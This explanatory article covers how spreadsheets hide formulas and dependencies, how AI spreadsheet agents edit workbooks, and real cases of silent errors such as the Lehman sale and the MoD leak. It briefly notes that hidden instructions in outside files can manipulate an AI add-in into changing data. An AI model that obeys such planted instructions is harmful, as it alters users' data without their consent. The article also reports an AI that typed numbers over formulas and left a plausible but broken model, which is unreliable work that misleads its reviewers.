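# Why spreadsheets are hard to automate safely: hidden formulas, cell dependencies and silent errors

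## How a spreadsheet calculates, and how AI systems edit one

A spreadsheet program keeps numbers, text and calculations in a grid of cells. The best-known are Microsoft Excel and Google Sheets. Companies, governments and households use spreadsheets for budgets, stock lists and financial forecasts, often without help from a programmer. As of late 2026, several large AI companies offer tools that edit spreadsheets in response to requests typed in ordinary language. The person who checks an edit sees mostly numbers, not the formulas that produced them. One change can alter many results, and a wrong number usually looks no different from a correct one.

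### Cells, formulas and references

A workbook is a spreadsheet file made of one or more sheets. Each sheet is a grid with lettered columns and numbered rows, so B2 is the cell in column B, row 2. An Excel sheet has 16,384 columns and 1,048,576 rows, far more than any screen can show.

A cell can hold a typed number or date, or it can hold a formula, which is an instruction that starts with an equals sign and calculates a result. If someone types =30+70 and presses Enter, the cell displays 100, which is the cell's value. The formula appears in the formula bar, a strip above the grid, when a user selects the cell. Someone reading a column of figures therefore can't tell, without clicking, which ones a person typed and which the program calculated.

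Most useful formulas contain references to other cells. A reference can name one cell (A10), a range of cells (A10:A20), or a cell in another sheet or workbook. Inputs!B2, for example, refers to cell B2 on the sheet named Inputs. Microsoft recommends references over numbers typed into formulas, because the result of =30+70+110 changes only when somebody rewrites the formula. A number typed where a formula or a reference to an input belongs is called a hardcoded value.

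### A small workbook

Suppose a business sells one product in six regions. Its workbook has three sheets. The Sales sheet lists the units sold in each region. The Inputs sheet holds the price and the cost rate, which is costs as a share of revenue. The Summary sheet calculates revenue, cost and profit.

| Cell | Meaning | What the cell holds | What the cell displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales!B2:B7 | Units in six regions | 100, 120, 90, 110, 130, 150 | The same numbers |
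| Sales!B8 | Total units | =SUM(B2:B7) | 700 |
| Inputs!B2 | Price | 20 | 20 |
| Inputs!B3 | Cost rate | 60% | 60% |
| Summary!B2 | Revenue | =Sales!B8*Inputs!B2 | 14,000 |
| Summary!B3 | Cost | =B2*Inputs!B3 | 8,400 |
| Summary!B4 | Profit | =B2-B3 | 5,600 |

All three sheets have a cell B2. The cost formula starts with B2 and gives no sheet name, so it uses the B2 on its own sheet, which holds revenue. The B2 cells on the other two sheets hold the price and the units sold in the first region.

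References can also change when someone copies a formula. By default, Excel treats a reference as a position relative to the cell that contains the formula. Say the business adds a second year of sales in column C and copies the revenue formula one column to the right. Excel turns the copy into =Sales!C8\*Inputs!C2. The reference to Sales is correct, but Inputs!C2 is empty, so revenue for the second year comes out as 0. Writing the reference as Inputs!$B$2 prevents this, because the dollar signs keep it the same in every copy.

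### Recalculation

When a cell changes, the program has to update the formulas that depend on it, which is called recalculation. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes three stages. Excel works out which cells depend on which others, puts the formulas in an order in which it can calculate them, and then calculates them. After an edit, it normally marks and recalculates only the cells that depend on the edited one, directly or through other cells, along with a few functions such as TODAY that it updates every time.

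If the business raises the price in Inputs!B2 from 20 to 22, the following happens:

1. Excel marks revenue, because its formula contains a reference to the price. It marks cost, which depends on revenue, and profit, which depends on both.
2. It calculates revenue as 700 × 22 = 15,400.
3. It calculates cost as 15,400 × 60% = 9,240.
4. It calculates profit as 15,400 − 9,240 = 6,160.

The user typed one number, and three cells on another sheet changed. Those cells are part of the edit's reach, which is all the cells whose values can change because of it. Total units stayed at 700 because they don't depend on the price.

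Excel recalculates automatically unless someone changes the setting. Recalculation can be slow in a large workbook, so a user can switch to manual mode, in which Excel waits for a command such as the F9 key. Until then, the Inputs sheet shows a price of 22 and the Summary sheet still shows a profit of 5,600. It is easy to end up in manual mode by accident because, according to Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*, the setting applies to all open workbooks in the desktop versions.

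Formatting can also make a cell's displayed value differ slightly from its stored value. Two cells that each hold 10.005 display $10.01 in currency format. Their sum displays $20.01 rather than $20.02, because Excel adds the stored values, not the rounded ones.

The saved file also keeps a copy of each formula's last calculated value, called the stored result. In an example from Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, the file has one entry for the formula SUM(A1:A5) and, next to it, another for its stored result, 15. In the small workbook, the file holds both SUM(B2:B7) and 700 for the total. Stored results let a program open a large workbook without calculating everything first, and they let software that cannot calculate formulas read the figures. A stored result is current only if a program recalculated it after the last change.

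### How AI systems enter a workbook

AI systems take part in spreadsheet work in several ways, and the ways differ in how much a person sees before a change happens.

The most limited role for an AI system is to suggest a formula. In Excel, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, can do this as soon as a user types an equals sign. Copilot uses the headers and nearby cells to complete the formula, then shows a preview of the result and a short explanation, according to Microsoft's *Turn Copilot formula suggestions on or off in Excel*. A user who typed an equals sign in Summary!B5 might see the formula =B4/B2 and its result, a profit margin of 40%. Copilot can also work from examples, so if the user types a few first names beside a column of full names, it offers one formula to fill the rest. Either way, the user has a single formula to read before accepting it.

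For larger jobs, an AI system can propose a plan. In Copilot's plan mode, the user reviews the approach before any editing starts. Google's Gemini also draws up a plan for approval before it builds a spreadsheet in Google Sheets, a feature launched in April (Google, 2026). ChatGPT users may have to request a plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* suggests asking the system, before a big edit, to outline which tabs and ranges it will modify. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, such as when the system intends to change the cost rate but the user meant the price. But the plan describes the changes in words, so a user who approves "raise the price to 22 and update the summary" may not have seen any of the formulas.

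A proposed edit is a change that the user sees and approves before it is made. Once the change is in the workbook, it is an applied edit, which the user can only inspect, correct or undo.

A spreadsheet agent is an AI system that reads a workbook and changes it over several steps. Many current products apply edits directly to the open workbook. Copilot in Excel, for example, opens in edit mode by default, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. In that mode it plans the steps, carries them out with Excel's own features and reviews the results, while the user watches and can press Stop. The feature was previously called Agent Mode, according to Microsoft's *How Excel got agentic*. It may run on one of Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models.

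Microsoft explains that the agent starts with a compact summary of the workbook's layout, values and formula dependencies, and fetches more detail when it needs it. The agent makes its edits through Excel, so Excel can recalculate after each one. Copilot can edit only when automatic calculation is switched on, which removes one cause of outdated results.

Other companies offer similar agents:

- Claude for Excel is an add-in from Anthropic that runs in a panel inside Excel. It warns the user before it overwrites existing data, Anthropic says, and seeks confirmation for risky operations. It does not support macros, which are small programs inside a workbook, or data tables, which recalculate one result for a series of different inputs.
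- ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets works from a sidebar in either program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also inspect and change an open Excel workbook through the add-in.
- Gemini in Google Sheets can build a whole spreadsheet from one request or edit an existing one. It began in English in the United States, and Google's *Expanded language support for building and editing spreadsheets with Gemini* (2026) added 28 languages in June.

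An AI system can also edit the saved file with code, without opening it in a spreadsheet program. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes a service in which Claude writes and runs code, for example in Python, in an isolated computing environment, and the user downloads the finished file. However, code that can write to a workbook may not be able to calculate its formulas. openpyxl's *Simple usage* states that openpyxl, a popular Python library, "never evaluates formula". Code that uses the library to change the price to 22 will save the new price but will not calculate the new profit of 6,160. Another program has to do that, either as a further step in the agent's work or when the user opens the file.

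Finally, the AI system can run as a function inside a cell. In Google Sheets, a user can type =AI("Classify the sentiment", D2) and click a button to generate the answer. Google limits the function to text and gives it no access to the spreadsheet as a whole, so the user must supply the relevant cells. Users also can't place it inside another function such as IF. Version history records the generated text as an edit by the user who clicked the button.

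Excel used to have a function like this, called COPILOT(), which Microsoft announced in August 2025 and tested with people in its preview programs. Microsoft advised them not to rely on it for numerical calculations or financial reporting, and warned that it could return a different answer each time it recalculated, whereas people expect a spreadsheet to give the same result for the same inputs. Microsoft announced the function's withdrawal on August 13 in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), and it stopped working on September 14, 2026. Microsoft said there that the change would streamline Copilot in Excel, and directed users to the side pane. The function never had a general release, which Microsoft had originally planned for January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*.

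According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, workbooks that used the COPILOT function keep its old answers as stored results until the cells recalculate and show the error #NAME?. Until then, a column of customer comments sorted into "positive" and "negative" looks the same as it did when the formulas worked.

### The argument against judging an edit by its appearance

The makers of these tools leave the final check to the user. Microsoft tells people to verify anything Copilot creates and to avoid using it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance. Anthropic does not recommend using Claude for Excel in audit-critical calculations without verification. It also warns that hidden instructions in files from outside sources can manipulate the add-in into changing data. OpenAI advises users to review formulas and changed cells, and to duplicate important files first.

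This is sensible advice, but a busy user may take it to mean a look at the Summary sheet to see whether the figures seem reasonable. The argument that such a look is not enough has four premises:

1. **Much of the logic behind a result is out of sight.** The grid normally shows values, the formula bar shows one formula at a time, and users can hide whole rows and sheets.
2. **An edit changes cells other than the one edited.** The new price altered three results on a different sheet from the one where the user typed it.
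3. **Wrong results often look right.** If an edit shortened the total to =SUM(B2:B6), units would fall from 700 to 550. With the price at 20, profit would fall from 5,600 to 4,400. Nothing on the Summary sheet would suggest that a region was missing.
4. **Neither the AI system nor its reviewer reliably finds wrong results.** Google's own figure for Gemini in Sheets, from April 2026, was a 70.48% success rate on SpreadsheetBench, a test built from real-world spreadsheets, and people who check spreadsheets miss errors too.

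If these premises hold, a reviewer should not accept an edit just because it looks right. Hidden logic and changes that spread between cells are part of how spreadsheets work, and they complicate edits by people as much as edits by AI systems. Evidence is needed to establish how often a wrong result looks right and how often anyone notices. Progress in AI could weaken this argument. If an agent reliably caught its own mistakes before it finished, its user would have much less need to check the formulas behind the numbers.

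## Formulas and data that are out of sight

Workbook content is hidden if someone reading only the displayed values would miss it. This happens in four ways. Cells normally display a formula's result instead of the formula itself. People hide rows, columns and whole sheets on purpose. Some logic is stored outside the cells, in names, rules, macros and links to other files. Colours, crossed-out text and comments can also carry meaning, which ordinary formulas ignore. A search for one kind of hidden content can easily miss another. For example, unhiding every row on a sheet does not reveal a macro.

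### The formula behind a value

Clicking a cell usually reveals its formula. In Excel and Google Sheets, pressing Ctrl and the grave accent key shows every formula on a sheet at once in place of the values. On the Summary sheet of the small sales workbook, this replaces the three figures with the formulas for revenue, cost and profit.

Suppose an edit replaces the cost formula with the hardcoded value 8,400, and nobody checks the cell. The sheet looks the same, and the profit is still correct. When the price later rises to 22, revenue increases to 15,400 but cost stays at 8,400, so the sheet shows a profit of 7,000 instead of 6,160.

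### Displayed values and stored values

Rounding in a cell's format can make a correct formula look wrong. Suppose Inputs!B3 holds a cost rate of 60.4% and is formatted to show no decimal places. The cell displays 60%, but Excel calculates with 60.4%, so the Summary sheet shows a cost of 8,456 and a profit of 5,544. A reviewer who multiplies 14,000 by the displayed 60% gets a cost of 8,400 and may mistakenly conclude that the formula is wrong. Anyone who copies the rate into another workbook by typing 60% will overstate the profit there by 56.

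Selecting the cell shows 60.4% in the formula bar, and adding decimal places shows it in the grid. *Releasing statistics in spreadsheets* (2021), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for people who publish official statistics in the UK, recommends rounding for readability and suggests leaving the underlying figures unrounded. Under the guidance, publishers should also tell readers when rounded totals don't equal the sum of their parts.

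Besides rounding a number, a cell's format can scale or hide it. In a table shown in thousands, a cell that holds 14,000 can display 14, so someone who types 15 to mean 15,000 stores 15. In Excel, a custom format of three semicolons hides the number, but formulas still use it.

### Rows, columns and sheets that people hide

People often have harmless reasons to hide part of a workbook. They may want to tidy away background figures, or to print only the main table. The methods differ in how easily someone else can spot them:

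- **Hidden rows and columns** leave a gap in the headings, such as a row 6 followed by a row 8. Selecting the rows on either side and choosing Unhide brings the missing one back.
- **Filtered rows** leave the same kind of gap. A small funnel symbol appears at the top of the filtered column, and clearing the filter restores the rows.
- **Hidden sheets** leave no gap. The UK government's *Hidden data* (2024), a leaflet for officials, suggests right-clicking any sheet tab to see whether the Unhide option is available.
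- **"Very hidden" sheets** don't appear in the Unhide list either. Someone has to open Excel's macro editor and change the sheet's Visible property.
- **Formulas under sheet protection** can disappear from the formula bar. The author marks a cell's formula as hidden and then protects the sheet. The cell still displays its value, but a click no longer shows how Excel calculated it. Removing the protection may require a password.

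Data can also be out of sight without any of these settings if its text is white on a white background or it is hundreds of columns to the right.

Excel's Document Inspector searches a file for many kinds of hidden content. However, it can't detect data moved to remote rows or columns, according to *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO also suggests checking whether a file is larger than expected for the data it should contain.

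Another method is to export a sheet as CSV, a plain-text format. *Creating and sharing spreadsheets* (2021), guidance from the UK's Government Digital Service, recommends this because the export includes hidden rows and columns. But it covers only the current sheet, so the user has to find and export any hidden sheets separately. A CSV file from Excel also contains displayed values rather than formulas, so the cost rate of 60.4% becomes 60%.

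Hiding a row does not normally remove it from a calculation. If someone hides row 7 of the Sales sheet, the five visible regions add up to 550 units, but the total still shows 700. A reviewer might think the total is wrong and change it to 550, which would leave out 150 units that the business sold.

Some formulas do depend on what is visible. SUBTOTAL(9,B2:B7) also adds the six regions, but skips any row that a filter has hidden. If Sales!B8 uses this formula, a user who filters out the sixth region and forgets to clear the filter cuts the total to 550 and the profit to 4,400 without editing a cell.

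Deleting hidden content is also risky. The Document Inspector has a Remove All button, but CFO's *Are hidden rows easily detected by others working with your spreadsheet* warns that formulas relying on the removed cells will show #REF! errors. If the cost rate were in a hidden row of the Inputs sheet, removing that row would break both cost and profit, although the user would at least see that something had gone wrong.

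### The 179 contracts in the Lehman sale

In September 2008 Barclays agreed to buy some of the assets of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just gone bankrupt. Barclays sent its law firm, Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, a spreadsheet of contracts at 7:48pm on September 18. The file had almost 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells, according to Computerworld's *Excel error gives Barclays too much Lehman*, which took its account from a later court motion. The firm had to reformat the list and convert it to a PDF to go on the bankruptcy court's website before midnight. It sent the PDF at 11:37pm.

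In one deal, a spreadsheet arrived with hidden rows listing contracts that were not supposed to be included. The ABA Journal reported that a first-year associate resized the rows while converting the file. Excel treats a hidden row as having a height of zero, so giving every row the same height makes the hidden ones visible again. According to affidavits described in Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep* (2008), the associate did not notice that the rows had been hidden or that they had reappeared.

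As a result, the list contained 179 contracts too many. The sale closed on September 22 with those contracts included, and nobody caught the mistake until October 1. Cleary Gottlieb then asked the court for relief from the sale order on grounds of mistake or excusable neglect.

The error occurred because hiding a row had come to mean "leave this contract out", and changing the row heights erased that meaning. No formula was wrong, and every contract on the list was real. Computerworld reported that the original spreadsheet also marked the unwanted contracts with an "N" for "No", which someone could have checked. A user might now ask a spreadsheet agent to reformat a list for printing, and few people would think of that as a risky edit.

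### The Ministry of Defence leak

In February 2022 an official at the UK's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to someone outside government. It concerned Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of them because they had worked with British forces. The official believed it held the names of 150 applicants, but it contained personal information connected with 18,714, according to *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach*, which John Healey gave to Parliament as Defence Secretary in July 2025. The ministry learned of the leak 18 months after the email, when details of nine people from the file appeared online.

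This was a data disclosure, not a calculation error. The ICO (2025) accepted that the official had meant to share the document and said the mistakes lay "with hidden data in the spreadsheet".

The leak still had serious consequences. The previous government set up a secret scheme to resettle people at risk, and a court order prevented the press from reporting the leak for almost two years. The government expects the leak to eventually cost about £850 million, according to BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, said it had too little evidence to be confident in that figure because the ministry had not recorded the scheme's costs separately.

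Accounts differ on where in the workbook the data was. BBC News describes a hidden tab (a hidden sheet). Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*, an article about a parliamentary committee's findings, describes hidden rows. The difference matters for prevention because exporting the visible sheet as CSV would have included hidden rows but left out a hidden sheet.

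In July 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee also published an inquiry, *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026). The committee called the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure" and not simply one person's mistake, according to Markson's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026). The ICO had published guidance on hidden data since at least 2015, central government had required checks for hidden tabs, columns and rows since June 2021, and the ministry had issued local guidance too. But telling staff to check for hidden data is not much use if they don't know that a spreadsheet can carry it, and the sender apparently did not, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary by a group that supports Afghan allies.

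### Logic outside the cells

Excel keeps several kinds of instruction in separate menus and windows, so someone could unhide every sheet, read every formula and still not know everything a workbook does. The table shows where to find these instructions, with examples from the sales workbook.

| Kind of logic | Where to find it in Excel | What can happen if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Defined name: a label for a cell, a range, a number or a formula | Formulas tab, Name Manager | The name CostRate holds 60% itself. A user changes Inputs!B3 to 65%, but the formula =B2\*CostRate still uses 60%. |
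| Validation rule: a limit on what people can type in a cell | Data tab, Data Validation | The rule allows cost rates from 0% to 100%. Code that edits the file writes 60 instead of 0.6, and the rule does not stop it. |
| Conditional format: a rule that changes a cell's appearance according to its value | Home tab, Conditional Formatting, Manage Rules | The rule turns low sales red but covers only six regions. Low sales in a seventh stay black. |
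| Macro: a small program in the workbook | Developer tab, Visual Basic | A macro copies the latest list price into Inputs!B2 whenever the workbook opens, and overwrites the price that a user typed. |
| Data query: an instruction to load data from another source | Data tab, Queries & Connections | A user corrects one region's units by hand. The next refresh brings the old number back. |
| Link to another workbook | Data tab, Edit Links or Workbook Links | The other file changes, but this workbook goes on using the value it saved earlier. |

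Several of these failures can follow from an edit that was correct at the time. The user who changed the cost rate to 65% and the user who corrected the units each typed the right number in the cell with the right label. The Inputs or Sales sheet looked fine straight after the edit, but the edit didn't last, or didn't work, because of something elsewhere in the program.

Pivot tables and links to other workbooks can also keep data that people think they have removed. A pivot table groups and totals a large list, for example to show sales by region, and Excel saves a copy of the list with it. According to the ICO, the table can remain connected to that data even after a user copies it to a new workbook or deletes the sheet that held the list. A link to another workbook can still work to some extent after someone deletes the other file, because Excel has stored a copy of the values.

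Macros are harder to check than the other items because reading them takes some programming knowledge. They are also lost when a spreadsheet is exported to CSV. *Creating and sharing spreadsheets* asks authors to write down which systems or processes could break if the code changes. Without such a note, a person or an AI system has to read the code before moving a cell to find out whether a macro writes to it.

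### Colour, strikethrough and comments

A reader can see colours and crossed-out text but not what they mean. Suppose the business closes its sixth region and someone puts a line through that row on the Sales sheet. The total stays at 700, because SUM still adds crossed-out numbers. That is correct if the line means "closed in December, but the sales still count", but the total should be 550 if it means "don't count this region". Nothing in the workbook shows which meaning was intended, so a new colleague would have to ask whoever drew the line.

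Many financial models use blue text for typed inputs and black for formulas. This helps reviewers as long as everyone follows the convention. If a typed number replaces a formula but stays black, it looks like a calculated result. AI systems can miss such signals or fail to keep them up to date.

Comments are easier to deal with because they use words. A cell with a comment has a small mark in its corner, and the Review tab can show all the comments on a sheet. A comment on the price such as "Agreed with the bank, do not change" is clear to anyone who opens it, but Excel will still accept a new price.

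The usual remedy is to put the meaning in a cell. *Creating and sharing spreadsheets* advises against using colour alone and recommends text labels wherever possible. Its main reason is accessibility, but labels also help with calculation. If column C of the Sales sheet contained "Open" or "Closed" for each region, the formula =SUMIF(C2:C7,"Open",B2:B7) would add only the open ones, and a reader could see both the rule and the reason for it.

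### Whether a spreadsheet is easy to inspect

Even so, spreadsheets show their users far more than most software does. An employee who doubts the net salary on a payslip can't click on the figure to see how the payroll program calculated it. In a spreadsheet, anyone who doubts the profit can click on it and find =B2-B3, then click on B2 and B3 in turn. Users can read the whole calculation this way, except for any formulas the author has concealed.

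*Excel as a Literate Computation Surface for AI* (Chauhan, 2026), written by the Microsoft corporate vice president in charge of Office products, makes a version of this argument for AI edits. An AI system that answers in prose gives a number and perhaps an explanation, but the reader can't run the explanation. An agent that works in Excel writes its calculation as formulas, so a reviewer who disagrees can correct a single cell, formula or assumption and let Excel update the rest. Checking the work then takes less effort than asking the AI system to do it again.

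Chauhan supports the argument with an internal Microsoft test in which the company's Excel agent updated a financial model of a public company after new quarterly results came out. The agent took the reported figures from the official filings and changed only the cells for the new quarter. It left the formulas for totals, margins and growth rates alone, so Excel recalculated those results. In a comparable update, a chat-based AI system relied on headline summaries, confused the company's forecasts with its actual results, and typed numbers over formulas. The finished spreadsheet "appeared plausible but was structurally compromised".

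The argument is right that a formula is much better evidence of how an AI system reached a number than a paragraph of explanation is. A reviewer who suspects a particular cell can usually check it in seconds. The test is weaker evidence of what happens when nobody suspects an error, because it compared two systems on one kind of task and did not measure how long a reviewer needs or how many faults a reviewer finds. The bad spreadsheet also looked plausible, even though it was as open to inspection as the good one and anyone could have clicked on the overwritten formulas.

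A person can inspect any cell in a spreadsheet but may not have time to inspect thousands. The sales workbook has four formulas, which a careful person can read in under a minute. Cleary Gottlieb had the Barclays spreadsheet for 3 hours and 49 minutes. Even if its lawyers had done nothing else, they would have had just over half a second for each of the 24,000 cells. Most of those cells presumably held contract details rather than formulas, but the 179 unwanted contracts were among those details. The ICO's *Information Commissioner calls on public authorities to stop using spreadsheets* (2023) advises public bodies to avoid spreadsheets with hundreds or thousands of rows and to invest in data management systems.

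Showing all the formulas on a sheet makes checking them faster but not unnecessary. A single typed number is easy to scroll past in a column of 1,000 copied formulas, and people who set out to check every formula still miss errors. Reading the formulas also doesn't reveal validation rules, macros or what a crossed-out row means.

A reviewer can save work by inspecting only what an edit has changed. This is sensible and suits Microsoft's argument well, since the agent in its test changed only a few inputs. But the reviewer has to know which other cells use those inputs, and the edited cell doesn't list them.

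## How one cell depends on others

A reader can trace the profit in the sales workbook back to its inputs by clicking through the formulas, but tracing the price forward is harder. Clicking on the price shows only the number 20, so to see what a new price will change, the reader has to search all the other formulas for references to that cell.

### Precedents, dependents and the dependency graph

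A precedent is a cell that a formula refers to, and a dependent is a cell whose formula refers to another cell. Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* gives the example of D10 containing =B5, which makes B5 a precedent of D10 and D10 a dependent of B5. Both terms also cover indirect links. Total units is an indirect precedent of profit, because profit depends on revenue, which depends on total units.

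A dependency graph is a map of these links. It has an arrow from each cell or range to every formula that uses it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs*, define a cell's dependents as all the cells that someone can reach from it by following the arrows. The sales workbook has a small graph:

| Cell | Direct precedents | Direct dependents | All dependents |
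|---|---|---|---|
| Units in first region (Sales!B2) | None | Total units | 4 |
| Total units (Sales!B8) | Units in six regions | Revenue | 3 |
| Price (Inputs!B2) | None | Revenue | 3 |
| Cost rate (Inputs!B3) | None | Cost | 2 |
| Revenue (Summary!B2) | Total units, price | Cost, profit | 2 |
| Cost (Summary!B3) | Revenue, cost rate | Profit | 1 |
| Profit (Summary!B4) | Revenue, cost | None | 0 |

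Excel follows dependencies forward from an edited cell to find which cells to recalculate. It saves the order of calculation in the workbook as a list called the calculation chain, according to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*. If a formula needs a cell that Excel hasn't calculated yet, Excel moves the formula further down the list.

### The reach of two edits

As the earlier rise to 22 showed, changing the price in Inputs!B2 alters three other cells, all on the Summary sheet.

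Changing the units in Sales!B2 alters four. Suppose someone corrects the first region's figure from 100 to 110:

1. Total units rise from 700 to 710.
2. Revenue rises from 14,000 to 14,200.
3. Cost rises from 8,400 to 8,520.
4. Profit rises from 5,600 to 5,680.

The first of these cells is on the Sales sheet and the others are on the Summary sheet. The order of calculation matters because profit depends on revenue both directly and through cost. If Excel calculated profit before cost, it would subtract the old cost from the new revenue and get 5,800.

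An edit's reach includes every cell the edit could change, even those that keep the same value this time. Suppose Sales!B9 contained =MAX(B2:B7), which finds the largest number of units in any region. B9 would depend on Sales!B2, but raising B2 from 100 to 110 would leave the maximum at 150, while raising it to 160 would change the maximum. Comparing the workbook before and after a single edit can therefore miss part of the reach.

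### Why reach is hard to see

When a user opens a formula, Excel highlights the cells it refers to, but only those on the same sheet. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2012), in *Detecting and Visualizing Inter-worksheet Smells in Spreadsheets*, found that this made formulas that refer to other sheets harder to understand. One financial analyst, whose formula had eight references to another sheet, complained that going back so often to look them up "makes me dizzy".

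Excel's Trace Dependents command draws arrows from a cell to the formulas that use it. The arrows are useful for checking one cell, but users have to turn them on cell by cell, and they become unreadable when many of them cross. *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams* (Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2010) reports both complaints from interviews with 27 analysts at Robeco, a Dutch asset manager. The analysts often took over workbooks from colleagues. They most wanted to know how the sheets were related (mentioned in 44% of the interviews) and which cells the formulas referred to (38%).

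Links between files are even harder to trace. Suppose a colleague's budget workbook refers to the profit in the sales workbook. Only the budget file records the link, so someone who changes the price in the sales file may not know that the budget exists.

Naming a cell can hide a link from a search. If the business gives the price cell, Inputs!B2, the name Price, it can write the revenue formula as =Sales!B8\*Price. The formula is easier to read, but searching the formulas for "Inputs!B2" will no longer find it.

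Lookup formulas depend on labels and positions as well as numbers. Suppose column A of the Sales sheet contains region names, with North in row 4. The formula =VLOOKUP("North",Sales!A2:B7,2,FALSE) finds the first row labelled North and returns 90 from the second column. If someone changes the label to North-East, the formula shows the error #N/A, although the sales figures are the same. If someone mistakenly labels row 2 North, the formula returns 100 without warning. The result also depends on the order of the columns, because the 2 in the formula means the second column of the range, whatever that column contains.

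### INDIRECT and OFFSET

Some formulas don't contain the address of the cell they use. They work it out during calculation.

INDIRECT turns text into a reference. Suppose the business adds a sheet called Forecast, laid out like the Sales sheet, and types the name of the sheet to use in Inputs!B5. The revenue formula becomes =INDIRECT(Inputs!B5&"!B8")\*Inputs!B2. If Inputs!B5 contains Sales, the formula joins it to "!B8" and uses the total in Sales!B8, and if Inputs!B5 contains Forecast, it uses Forecast!B8.

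Neither address appears in the formula. Changing the first region's units would change revenue, cost and profit whenever Inputs!B5 contained "Sales", but a person or program searching for references to Sales!B8 would find none and might conclude that the change affects only the total.

OFFSET starts from one cell and moves a given number of rows and columns. The formula =OFFSET(Sales!B1,Inputs!B6,0) moves down from Sales!B1 by the number of rows in Inputs!B6. If that number is 3, the formula returns the third region's 90 units. If somebody changes it to 7, the formula returns the total, 700, instead of one region's units. *Translating Relational Queries into Spreadsheets* (2013) points out that nobody can know which cell OFFSET will use until the program has calculated OFFSET's arguments.

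Excel recalculates INDIRECT and OFFSET, and everything that depends on them, every time it recalculates the workbook. This keeps the values up to date but makes recalculation somewhat slower. It also doesn't help a reader see where a formula might get its data.

Other formulas can do similar work within fixed limits. =INDEX(Sales!B2:B7,Inputs!B6) also picks a region by number, but can only return one of the six cells in the range. Typing 7 produces a #REF! error instead of the total. *The Power of Spreadsheet Computations* (2013) explains that these limits let a program check for some problems before it calculates anything. *Proposed Spreadsheet Transparency Definition and Measures* (2018) suggests limiting INDIRECT similarly, by making users choose from a list. In the sales workbook, a rule that allowed only Sales or Forecast in Inputs!B5 would leave two possible targets to check.

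### How an early mistake travels

The sales workbook has a short chain of formulas, but the chain in a financial model can have thousands of steps. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called DayMonthYear, in which an AI system has to build a financial model of a company and then use it to estimate what the company is worth. The model covers ten years day by day, and its income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement must agree on each of the 3,653 days. The researchers estimate that the task would take a person about nine hours.

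Each day's closing cash depends on the previous day's. If someone leaves a $100 expense out of the cash flow on day 1, the cash balance is $100 too high on all 3,653 days. The same mistake on day 1,000 makes the balance wrong on 2,654 days. Someone who notices the wrong balance on the last day may have to trace it back through thousands of correct formulas to find the one that caused it.

A mistake in a copied formula can be worse because it adds up. If the formula leaves out $100 every day, the total is off by $365,300 after 3,653 days.

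The monthly figures must also come from the daily ones. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in a 28-day February. Dividing the yearly cost of $36,500 by 12 gives $3,041.67 for both. The total for the year is still right, so the mistake is easy to miss. Dividing by 12 also breaks the link between each month and its own days, so a later correction to one day in January will be spread over all twelve months.

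### Circular references

A circular reference occurs when a formula depends on its own result, directly or through other cells. If A1 contains =B1+1 and B1 contains =A1+1, Excel can't put them in calculation order, because each depends on the other's result.

Excel usually treats a circular reference as a mistake. It shows a warning the first time, but it may not warn the user about later ones in the same session, according to Microsoft's *Remove or allow a circular reference in Excel*. The affected cell can show 0 or the last value Excel calculated. A user could easily mistake the old value for a current one, although the status bar at the bottom of the window still shows "Circular References".

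Some financial models, including DayMonthYear, contain circular references on purpose. DayMonthYear values a company by estimating its future cash and reducing the later amounts, because money received later is worth less today. The discount rate, which determines the size of the reduction, is the average return that lenders and shareholders expect, weighted by how much of the company each group finances. The shareholders' weight depends on the value of their stake, which in turn depends on the discount rate.

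One way to solve this is to guess the value of the equity, calculate the discount rate from it, use the rate to calculate a new value, and repeat. In an example from Poeltl and colleagues, an AI system guesses $60 million, gets $80 million and reports that without repeating the calculation. The reported value then doesn't match the discount rate used to produce it, which was based on the $60 million guess.

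Suppose a company produces $9.6 million in cash every year indefinitely and has $40 million of debt. Its lenders expect a return of 5% and its shareholders expect 10%. Dividing the yearly cash by the discount rate gives the value of the whole company, and subtracting the debt gives the value of the equity.

| Round | Equity assumed | Discount rate | Equity calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.0 million | 8.00% | $80.0 million |
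| 2 | $80.0 million | 8.33% | $75.2 million |
| 3 | $75.2 million | 8.26% | $76.2 million |
| 4 | $76.2 million | 8.28% | $76.0 million |

The answer settles at $76 million, so stopping after the first round would overstate the equity by $4 million.

Excel can repeat the calculation automatically, a feature called iterative calculation. By default it stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if every value in the loop changes by less than 0.001. Microsoft warns that the results don't always settle. They can move further apart with each round or switch back and forth between two values. In some loops, the result depends on chance. *The Power of Spreadsheet Computations* gives an example in which changing one cell makes either of two others change from 0 to 1, and nobody can tell from the formulas which one will change.

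Excel takes the iterative calculation setting from the first workbook that the user opens and applies it to any others, according to *Working with Circular references in Excel*. A model that needs iterative calculation can therefore work one day and show a warning the next if the user opens a different file first. Microsoft recommends leaving the feature off in most worksheets.

### Dependencies in real workbooks

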